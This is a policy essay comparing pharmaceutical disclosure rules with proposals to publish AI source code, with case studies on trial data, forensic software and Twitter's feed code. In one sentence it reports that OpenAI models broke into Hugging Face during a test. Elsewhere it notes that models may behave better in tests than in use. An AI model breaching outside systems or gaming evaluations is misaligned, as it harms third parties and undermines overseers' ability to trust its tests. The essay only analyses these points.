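The FDA still publishes rejection letters, but nobody can count on it to do so. One reason is that Congress may have to change the statute before the agency can disclose letters about withdrawn applications, as CSPI concluded. Another is the staff time needed to redact the letters. Scott Gottlieb, who considered publishing them as FDA commissioner and decided against it, later said that this had been the obstacle and "never industry objections", according to Life Science Leader. Anyone drafting a disclosure rule with exceptions for secrets should budget for the staff who will apply those exceptions.

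### Europe publishes more of the trial evidence

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes much longer documents than the FDA does. Under a policy in force since 2015, it posts the clinical reports that companies submit. A clinical study report runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and describes one trial's methods and results, with a detailed account of harms. The EMA posts these reports after it decides on an application or the company withdraws it.

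Companies can ask the EMA to black out commercially confidential passages, but they have to justify each one. In its review of the first year, the EMA counted about 1.3 million published pages and found commercial redactions on roughly 0.01% of them. This is good evidence against drug companies' earlier warnings that the reports were full of commercial secrets. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected a company's argument that clinical study reports should be presumed confidential.

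The EMA suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, though it later made an exception for Covid-19 products. It restarted in September 2023, at first only for drugs with new active substances. In its policy, the agency also envisaged publishing data on individual patients at a later stage, but it has not begun to do so.

The FDA started a similar pilot programme in 2018, inviting companies to let it publish the main study reports for up to nine newly approved drugs. Only one company took part, with a prostate cancer drug, and the agency ended the pilot in 2020.

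### What stays secret

Under section 314.430, the FDA withholds three kinds of information from the public even after it approves a drug: manufacturing methods and quality controls, production and sales figures, and quantitative formulas. The label of the blood-pressure pill lists lactose and magnesium stearate, but the FDA will not disclose how many milligrams of each the pill contains. Injected drugs are a partial exception, since their labels must give the quantities of most inactive ingredients.

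The FDA defines a trade secret narrowly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012), it is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods. It must relate directly to production and result from innovation or substantial effort. A factory's method for coating pills would qualify, but the finding that a pill causes liver damage would not, because nobody uses that finding to make the pill. Other business information can still be confidential under a separate category.

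General US trade secret law is far broader than the FDA's wording. The law firm Finnegan (2022) notes that the federal statute under which companies sue over stolen secrets covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, and expressly includes "programs, or codes". To be protected, the information must be valuable because others do not know it, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

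Once a drug is on the market, the company can no longer protect as a trade secret anything a buyer can learn by examining it, as FDLI's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the Medical Product Approval Process* points out. A rival's chemists can buy a blood-pressure pill and measure what is in it, but they will find it much harder to work out the temperatures, timings and purification steps used in the factory. A 2009 Department of Justice guide to disclosure law cites a court decision that treated drug manufacturing processes as trade secrets.

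A drug's manufacturing process can stay secret for decades. Doctors have prescribed the hormone drug Premarin since 1942, but its maker, Wyeth, never published its process for extracting the hormones from the urine of pregnant mares. Natural Biologics, a company that wanted to supply the ingredient for a generic version, obtained details from a retired scientist who had worked on the process. Wyeth sued, and in 2003 a federal court permanently barred Natural Biologics from the business.

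The public also lacks most patient-level data, meaning the record of each participant's treatment, measurements and side effects. Companies send this data to the FDA, which does not publish it, partly for privacy, since a rare disease, an age and a hospital can together identify someone. Many large companies now let researchers apply to use the data on controlled systems, but the company or a review panel decides who gets access and on what terms.

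### What companies get in return

Drug companies can live with this much disclosure because the law stops competitors from exploiting it for years. A patent prevents others from making or selling the invention. A separate protection, exclusivity, prevents the FDA from accepting or approving certain competing applications, whether or not the company has a patent. The US terms are:

| Protection | Length | What it blocks |
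|---|---|---|
| Patent | 20 years from filing, with a possible extension of up to 5 years | Making, using or selling the patented invention |
| Exclusivity for a new active ingredient | 5 years from approval | Applications that rely on the original company's trials, though a rival that challenges a patent may apply after 4 |
| Exclusivity for a new use or form of a known drug | 3 years, if approval required new clinical trials | Approval of copies with that change |
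| Exclusivity for a rare disease | 7 years | Approval of the same drug for the same disease |
| Exclusivity for a biologic, a drug made from living cells or organisms | 12 years | Approval of near-copies, though rivals may apply after 4 |
| Reward for studying a drug in children | 6 months | Adds to the drug's existing protection |

Congress set the basic terms for ordinary drugs in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. Before the Act, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug often had to run its own trials to show what was already known. The Act lets a generic company rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective. The generic must have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and be given the same way. Its maker must also show that the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount and at nearly the same speed.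 The usual test compares blood levels in a few dozen volunteers, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' levels has to fall between 80% and 125%.

The generic company never receives the original recipe. It develops its own manufacturing process and often chooses different inactive ingredients. Generics now fill about nine in ten US prescriptions, so keeping the original company's methods secret has not prevented competition on most drugs. Complex products such as Premarin have been much harder to copy.

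In exchange, the Act restores some of the patent time the original company lost to testing and review. The extension equals half the time spent on human trials after the patent was granted, plus all the time the FDA spent on its review. It cannot exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval. Suppose the patent office granted the blood-pressure pill's patent in 2013. The trials then took seven years and the review took one, so the extension is 7 ÷ 2 + 1, or 4.5 years. This moves the patent's expiry from January 2030 to July 2034, twelve and a half years after approval.

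A generic company can try sooner than that. Exclusivity for the new ingredient ends in January 2027, but a company that claims the patent is invalid, or that its product does not infringe it, can apply a year earlier. If the patent owner sues promptly, the FDA generally cannot approve the copy until July 2029, seven and a half years after the original approval, unless the generic company wins in court first. The first company to bring such a challenge can earn 180 days during which the FDA approves no other challenger's copy.

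This timetable is why the company can tolerate the publication of its trial results. A competitor can read them on the day of approval, but for years it cannot use them to get a copy approved. If nobody defeats the patent, outsiders may have to wait until 2034 to claim the full trial reports under section 314.430.

### What outsiders found in the files

The clearest evidence that disclosure matters comes from comparing what companies told the FDA with what doctors could read in journals. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for 12 antidepressants the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. They listed 74 trials with 12,564 patients from the FDA's reviews, searched for a publication of each trial, and compared the results.

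The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were, by 32% on average and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

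Each antidepressant still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials from the FDA's data, though by a smaller margin than in the published trials. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials to journals or editors had rejected them. Nobody could have measured the difference between the published results and the full results without the FDA's records, because the journals contain no trace of unpublished trials.

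Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with four newer antidepressants and found 30 trials, half of them positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) had appeared in journals as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Trial registration became common between the two groups of drugs and probably helped, but journals and companies changed their policies in the same years, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law.

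A second case concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the US as Paxil. In the 1990s its maker, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran a trial called Study 329, which compared paroxetine with an older drug and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. The 2001 journal article on the trial described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for concealing evidence about the drug's use in children. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials in a public register.

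Le Noury and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and other serious harms, in the paroxetine group than the original article had conveyed. Part of the gap arose because the first investigators had recorded some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that would alarm few readers.

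The original investigators defended their work, and some of the reanalysts had served as experts for people suing over antidepressants. The reanalysis also did not prompt regulators' warnings about paroxetine in young people, which came more than a decade earlier. Its main value is in showing what summaries can conceal. To check how the investigators had classified harms, the team needed the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages. GSK granted access only through a restricted remote system, and the team reviewed the forms for only about a third of the patients. US law would not have given the public those forms.

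The register that GSK created under the settlement soon exposed a problem with another of its drugs. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, combined the results of 42 trials of GSK's diabetes drug Avandia, which included about 28,000 patients. The trials came from the register, FDA documents and journals, and many had never been published. There were 86 heart attacks among patients who took the drug and 72 in the comparison groups, which were smaller overall. Adjusted for group size, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The odds of death from heart disease were 64% higher, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

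Avandia's sales collapsed, and in 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not seriously raise the risk of heart disease. In 2010 the FDA heavily restricted Avandia, and the EMA recommended taking it off the European market.

The finding remained in dispute. Most of the trials had few heart attacks and some had none, so the result depended on the method used to combine them. Other statisticians used different methods on the same figures and got weaker results that were compatible with no added risk. GSK's own large trial, which followed 4,447 patients, found more heart failure but no overall increase in hospital admissions or deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Critics distrusted that trial because patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. After outside experts rechecked the trial's data, the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in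 2013.

Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, reexamined the question using individual patient records from 33 trials. They found 33% higher odds of heart attack, heart failure or death combined, mostly because of heart failure. For heart attacks alone the increase was 17%, with a confidence interval that included zero. The patient records also showed heart attacks that were missing from the public summaries. Nissen and Wolski were right to raise the alarm with the information they had, but the summaries could not establish the size of the risk. Regulators on two continents had to act before anyone outside could examine the underlying data.

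### Late and missing results

Disclosure duties work only if companies and universities obey them. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked every trial it could identify as due to report under the US rules that took full effect in 2017. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported within the one-year deadline, 964 had reported late, and more than a third had not reported results. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, perhaps because they employ staff to deal with regulators.

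In 2022 an audit by the inspector general of the US health department found much the same problem among taxpayer-funded trials. The audit covered 72 trials supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with results due in 2019 or 2020, and about half had posted their results late or not at all. The NIH had continued to fund new research by some of the people responsible.

The FDA can fine an offender more than $10,000 for each day that trial results are overdue, and the NIH can withhold grant money. But when DeVito and colleagues published their study, which identified over 1,500 overdue trials from public records alone, the FDA had not fined anyone. The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress created the duty to report results.

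## Testing the comparison between models and drugs

Supporters of publication usually mention drugs in a sentence and move on. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models, like new drugs, reach millions of people who cannot judge the product for themselves, and a bad one could do serious harm.
2. Drug companies have to disclose what they sell and how they tested it.
3. The law should treat products with similar risks in similar ways.
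4. A model's source code corresponds to what drug companies disclose.

If all four are true, frontier developers should have to publish their source code.

The premise about risk is reasonable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based on published research and interviews with 20 experts, concluded that general-purpose AI models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It also called the modelling of their risks "poor or non-existent", so an opponent can fairly object that researchers have counted the harms of drugs but only predicted many of the harms of AI. But not knowing a product's risks is a reason to test it, which is why drug law requires trials.

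Drug law requires companies to disclose test results but mostly not manufacturing methods, which the FDA keeps secret even after approval. It is fair to treat similar risks alike, unless the products differ in a way that changes the rule's effect. The weakest premise is that publishing source code is comparable to drug disclosure.

### Molecule, recipe, label and trial

A drug has a molecule, a recipe for making it, a label and a record of trials. An AI system has a rough counterpart for each, and the choice of counterpart determines which disclosure rule the comparison supports.

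| Drug | Closest part of an AI system | What US drug law does | Rule this suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Weights | Makes its identity public | Identify the exact model or, on a bolder reading, publish the weights |
| Recipe | Training code, settings and mixture of data | Shows it to the regulator and keeps it from the public | Show it to a regulator in confidence |
| Label | System card and instructions for use | Makes it public | Publish the intended uses, limits and known dangers |
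| Trial | Tests of what the model can do and how it behaves | Makes the plan and summary results public | Publish test plans and results |

Training code corresponds to a drug's manufacturing recipe. Inference code has no close counterpart, but it most resembles factory equipment, since it produces each answer on the company's servers. Drug law allows both the recipe and the equipment to be kept secret, so a law modeled closely on it would let developers keep their source code from the public. Patents do require disclosure, but they grant a monopoly in exchange, while a publication requirement alone would give developers nothing in return.

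A supporter might reply that a drug's molecule matters most, because it is what acts on the patient, and that its identity is public. This is a better argument for publishing weights than for publishing code, but publishing weights is closer to giving away the drug and the means to make more of it than to publishing its formula. The formula for aspirin has been public for more than a century, and reading it doesn't give anyone aspirin, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights has the model and can copy it.

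The supporter's stronger reply is that anyone can buy a pill and have a laboratory analyse it without asking the manufacturer. A researcher who studies a closed model has to send questions to the company's servers, under terms the company wrote and from an account it can close. Outsiders can therefore examine a drug more freely than a closed model, even though the drug's recipe is secret. A law could correct this by giving qualified researchers the right to test models without losing their accounts for it.

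Some early advocates of the comparison were thinking mainly of trials. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (reposted by the Information Professionals Association), Groth, Nitzberg and Russell asked for transparency about how algorithms work and what companies use them for. But they criticized ordinary software testing for checking only whether new code runs as expected and whether updates slow the system down, which they likened to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients. Reading the source code of a language model has a similar limitation, because a flawless program can run a model that gives dangerous advice.

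### The case for borrowing from drug law

The best-known case for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) by Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice. The paper proposed that a federal agency approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Developers would have to show that each algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use.

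He argued that lawsuits after the fact would not be enough, because it may be impossible to tell who was at fault. One company might sell the code, another the training data, and a customer might combine them for a purpose neither had imagined. He also noted that Congress repeatedly strengthened the FDA only after a disaster, and urged legislators to act before an AI disaster. His history is accurate but one-sided, since he counts the disasters that stricter rules might have prevented and leaves out the patients who waited for useful drugs.

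Tutt gave the example that such an agency might require a self-driving car to show, with 95% confidence, that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Under a statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The car would therefore need to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. That is a heavy burden, but testers would at least know to count miles and fatal accidents. A general assistant that drafts contracts, writes software and comforts lonely people has no unit of use comparable to the mile.

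The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's great achievement was to make companies produce information. It calls the idea of an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and does not endorse a new agency. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, has written that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies did the research because they could not sell the drug without it. Large technology companies, by contrast, can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

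Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself. A drug company also makes much of its profit from new products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers release new models even more often, so they should have a similar incentive. But the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, while an AI regulator would depend on a much younger science of testing.

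AI Now Institute also concluded that documentation duties alone would be a "step-change" from the lack of accountability in AI. Such duties would make companies keep better internal records and give enforcement agencies something to examine when things went wrong. This was a group of experts' judgement, not a measured effect. Leading developers now report test results in their system cards, so the conclusion holds better for training data than for test results.

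These advocates disagree about where to put the approval gate, the point at which a developer must satisfy the regulator before proceeding. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it at the general-purpose model, because a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach works best on a finished application, such as a hiring tool, since nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. Each is right about a different kind of harm. A regulator can judge whether a hiring tool is fair only by examining how employers use it, but a model's ability to help someone make a weapon is the same whichever app they use.

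Opponents object to requiring prior approval at any stage. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, warn that it would lead to technological stagnation. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes part of their case, noting that a series of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies, and that the FDA often relies on experts with ties to the industry. About a quarter of the members of its advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

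### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell offer the most careful test of the comparison. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires tests and can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let this work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The table adds a rough verdict on each condition.

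| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule that the law defines | A model that developers and users can alter after release | Partly met |
| Identifiable firms | The company that files the application | A few well-known developers, but many companies that adapt their models | Met for the original developers |
| Ways to measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples of patients | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | Mostly unmet |
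| Observable testing | Trials that the FDA, hospitals and outside scientists all know about | Tests that developers run largely in private | Mostly unmet |
| Observable development | Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need data centres that others can detect, but smaller and foreign projects may escape notice | Partly met |

Deciding what counts as the same AI product is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. If a developer trains an approved model for another week, or a customer connects it to new tools, someone has to decide whether the result is a new product that needs its own approval. Such changes can also make it harder for regulators to learn from accidents. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about an AI model may concern dozens of altered versions,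 and a fault in one may be absent from the rest.

Measuring the risk is harder still. Drug researchers know where to look for most harms and have standard ways to estimate their likelihood. AI developers use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but testers tend to try only the attacks they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

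A regulator also cannot easily see whether companies have done the tests. Even drug companies are slow to finish studies once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they had promised five years later. Close supervision can also take a large staff. The US government employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. OpenAI's recent system cards include work by outside testers, but no US regulator sees every test a frontier developer runs.

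People outside the FDA also help protect patients. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, so a mistake by the FDA does not automatically reach every patient. Most people who use a chatbot have no such expert between them and the company.

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks as the greatest obstacles, and the second as perhaps more important. They add that nothing in their analysis is "an impossibility result". US drug law began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs. Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. A legislature could likewise begin with reporting duties for AI and add a veto once the tests were good enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends much the same sequence, starting with light approval requirements and strong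 transparency.

The five conditions require the regulator to examine the product, the company and the tests. It can do this confidentially, so none of the conditions requires publication.

### Differences that weaken the comparison and differences that strengthen it

Two differences between models and drugs are reasons not to publish as much about models, or at least not to copy the FDA's methods. The more serious difference is that models are easier to copy. A rival that knows a drug's formula still needs a factory and the FDA's approval, while someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, points out that obtaining the weights is equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. It therefore proposes that the regulator check a developer's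 security before training begins, because thieves can take a model that the company never releases. By contrast, a drug that fails its trials poses little danger if the company never sells it.

Models also change more often than drugs and have far more uses. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, a chapter of its 2024 report, contrasts a drug, "a fixed object", with AI systems that vary as companies update them and new data flows in. The FDA also tests a drug against agreed outcomes for a particular disease, while a general assistant has no single use to test against. These differences are real but easy to exaggerate. Drug regulation already copes with some unpredictability, since doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved. For medical software that uses AI, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the product, which lets the company make those changes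 without a new application.

Two other differences favour more scrutiny of AI. Testers can examine software repeatedly without putting a patient at risk. They can also give a model the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and any consistent difference in its answers must come from the name. A drug trial doesn't allow this kind of comparison because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so researchers can't see how that patient would have done on the other.

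Testers can also run far more tests on a model than on a drug. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial without a particular harm, the harm probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a model passes 3 million test conversations, it probably fails in fewer than one in a million, provided the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure. Even a rate that low may be too high. If a popular assistant held a billion conversations a day, one failure in a million would mean 1,000 failures daily.

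Testing can also harm outsiders, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did during a test. Still, the fact that tests are cheap and repeatable is a strong argument for letting more people run them. Those people would need access to the running model, or in some cases its weights, but could do most of this testing without the training code.

The case for disclosure is also stronger because AI affects people who never chose to use it. With most drugs, the patient takes the risk and can read the leaflet and refuse the pill. When an employer uses AI to sort job applications or a bank uses it to judge borrowers, the risk falls on the applicants and borrowers. The AI Now Institute stresses that these people often cannot opt out, and that information which helps a company choose a system may do little for a person the system has harmed.

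This goes beyond anything in a drug label. A rejected job applicant needs to know that the employer used an AI system, how often the system makes mistakes about people like them, and how to challenge the decision. The inference code would provide none of this. Publishing error rates and requiring employers to tell applicants about the system would help.

### Approval and publication are separate claims

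The comparison with drugs often merges the proposal that a regulator should approve AI models before companies sell them with the proposal that the models' contents should be public. Advocates of approval rarely ask for the contents to be published. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview with the two researchers who wrote *Safe before sale*, one of the speakers lists what matters about the FDA's system, including the burden of proof on the developer, and says the system is "not just a transparency regime".

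Aircraft certification shows that a regulator can approve a product without publishing its design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of plane after reviewing its design and tests, and has explicit rules to protect the design data that manufacturers submit. *Certified Safe* bases its scheme for AI on this process. A developer would need permission to train any model above a computing threshold. It would then agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one, and could release the model only after meeting every requirement. The proposal treats confidentiality as essential, because much of a frontier developer's value lies in what it knows.

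*Certified Safe* credits the FAA with a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people on a type of plane the FAA had certified. Confidential approval can be very effective, but the public then depends on the regulator to notice what the company has missed or played down.

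Publication is also possible without approval. Companies in the US can generally sell dietary supplements without the FDA's approval, but must list the ingredients on the label. Open-source software is another example, since anyone may read its source code and no regulator has to approve it.

The two disasters that shaped US drug law show when knowing a drug's contents helps. In 1937 the drug maker S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA already knew that the chemical was deadly, so a full list of ingredients might have warned a chemist in time. Such a list would not have helped with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of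 children around the world, because nobody at the time could have seen the danger in its formula. Only proper testing would have revealed it.

Most of a frontier model's dangers are like thalidomide's, in that outsiders would have to run the model and watch what it does to find them. A harmful reward visible in the training code would be the closest equivalent to antifreeze in a drug, and that possibility is the best support the drug comparison gives to publishing code.

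Publishing weights could undermine approval, because a regulator that found a danger after release could not recall the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends tiered access for evaluators, with more for those who need it, to protect intellectual property and reduce the risk of leaks.

However, publication can still be necessary after a regulator approves a drug. Outsiders using the FDA's files found that journals had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants the agency had approved. This is strong evidence for publishing what a regulator relied on, but the files contained trial results, not manufacturing instructions. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* leaves open how much of AI companies' submissions should be published directly, partly because start-ups may fear that larger rivals would benefit.

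Tutt borrows a useful approach to such questions from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who describes disclosure as a choice about how much to reveal, to whom and when. Under drug law, that choice differs for summary results, full trial reports and manufacturing methods.

Disclosure rules for AI based on those for drugs would make test plans, results and serious incidents public, give vetted researchers access to the model, and let a regulator inspect the training code in confidence. A legislature could adopt these rules whether or not it also required approval before release. Supporters who also want the source code made public need an argument that does not depend on the comparison with drugs. They would have to show that outsiders could learn something important from the code that they could not learn from tests.

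## Estimating what outsiders would learn from published code

The best argument for publication, which doesn't depend on the comparison with drugs, is that independent readers find faults the company's own tests miss. Developers overlook their own mistakes and sometimes have reasons to hide them, and outsiders don't share their assumptions or motives. A developer who expects strangers to read the code may also write it more carefully. AI coding tools strengthen the argument because they can search a program too long for any volunteer to read.

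Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it closely. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, sat in public code for two years before researchers reported it in 2014, even though a large share of websites relied on the library. Criminal defendants have a much stronger motive to examine code, and two court cases show what their experts found.

### A DNA program that discarded evidence

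New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome and multiplies them together.

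Leaving out one place can therefore change the result considerably. Suppose 14 places together give a ratio of 500 and the 15th gives 0.1, which favours the suspect. Multiplying the two gives 50, which the lab would describe as "moderate" support for the prosecution. Without the 15th place, the ratio is 500, or "strong" support.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the program was leaving out places in the DNA. The lab took FST offline soon after its debut in April 2011 and brought it back in June with a new function. The function dropped a place whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. The lab did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. It went on to use FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations and for years refused to let defence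 experts see the code, even in confidence.

In July 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant evidence and put it under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The defence's experts then found the function. Caproni lifted the order the following year at the request of a news organisation, which posted the code online, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

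Publication also let Matthews and colleagues run FST on the 439 samples the lab had used to validate it, once with the function on and once with it off. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24%. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected samples with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the result implicated the person only when the function dropped data.

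Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people. Their own table barely supports this, because five other results moved in the opposite direction and FST wrongly implicated someone 23 times both with the function and without it. They base the claim on a plot of all four ratios that FST calculates for each comparison, but the lab reported only the lowest. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. A lab official swore in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". That is hard to believe, because the function altered the data used in a quarter of the lab's test samples.

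### A breath test with one serious error

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) concerned the Alcotest, a machine that measures the alcohol in a driver's breath with both infrared light and a fuel cell. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged it. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code on any terms, and the retired judge in charge found the machine reliable after four months of hearings without the code. The Supreme Court then sent the case back so the defendants could have the code examined. The two sides could not agree on a neutral reviewer, so each hired its own software firm.

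Draeger's expert found the worst error. If a driver's first two breath samples disagree too much, the machine takes a third, which makes six readings, two from each sample. The programmer had reserved memory for only four, so the machine could lose the second fuel-cell reading and, if that was the lowest, report the next lowest instead. For example, if the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, the machine would put the driver over New Jersey's limit of 0.08 when the correct result was under it.

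Neither firm noticed that the software sometimes raised the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's age. A Draeger programmer revealed this near the end of his testimony. The defendants' expert alleged thousands of other programming errors, but the court regarded most of them as matters of style and found that only the memory error could produce a wrong report.

The court upheld the machine with conditions. The state had to recalculate every result based on three samples, recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, and restore a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. Future versions had to print their software version number on each report. Five years later the challengers argued that the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court again upheld the machine, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability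 of Alcotest* (2013).

The New Jersey Supreme Court relied partly on black-box testing, which compares a machine's inputs with its outputs and ignores its workings. In these tests, the Alcotest had correctly measured solutions of known strength. Such tests would miss the memory error, because it appeared only when a driver gave a third sample. The fuel-cell adjustment came to light only when the programmer testified, so a law that gives outsiders the code may also need to let them question its programmers.

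Both cases support the claim that independent readers find real faults, but experts first found those faults through court-ordered access, without general publication. Both programs also did a single job by following rules that people had written, so the code contained nearly everything that determined the result.

### What X's code revealed about its feed

X's recommendation system is closer to a language model, since it combines written code with a learned model. The company, then called Twitter, published much of the code in March 2023. To rank a post, the system used a neural network of about 48 million weights to predict how likely the user was to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. It multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results.

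Twitter also published the multipliers. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75, and a report for −369. Suppose the network gave a post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. Its score would be 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.369, or about −0.05, because the small chance of a report would outweigh the chances of a like and a reply combined. The multipliers were useful information about the company's priorities, and they came from the documentation that accompanied the code.

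Readers also found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owned the company. Twitter said it used the labels only to measure the effects of changes, and soon removed them. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000. The release could not confirm or refute this, because code published in late March could not show what the company had been running six weeks earlier.

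Outsiders still could not work out why a particular user saw a particular post. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that doing so also required the trained models and the data, which Twitter had withheld. Researchers learned more about the feed's effects by observing it. In the month before Twitter published its code, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter chose for about 800 users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Among political posts, 62% of those Twitter chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones.

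X published a new version in January 2026 that revealed less in one important respect, because the company had moved decisions from written rules into learned weights. X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relied mostly on a transformer based on its Grok model. The code listed the actions the model predicted, such as likes, replies and blocks, but X withheld the multipliers for those actions, citing security.

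### The accidental release of Claude Code

In March 2026 outsiders got to read the code of a leading AI product without the developer's consent. The product was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on the company's servers. On 31 March a security researcher noticed that version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that led to the full source code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed the leak and that its spokesperson blamed "human error, not a security breach". A similar mistake had exposed an early version in February 2025.

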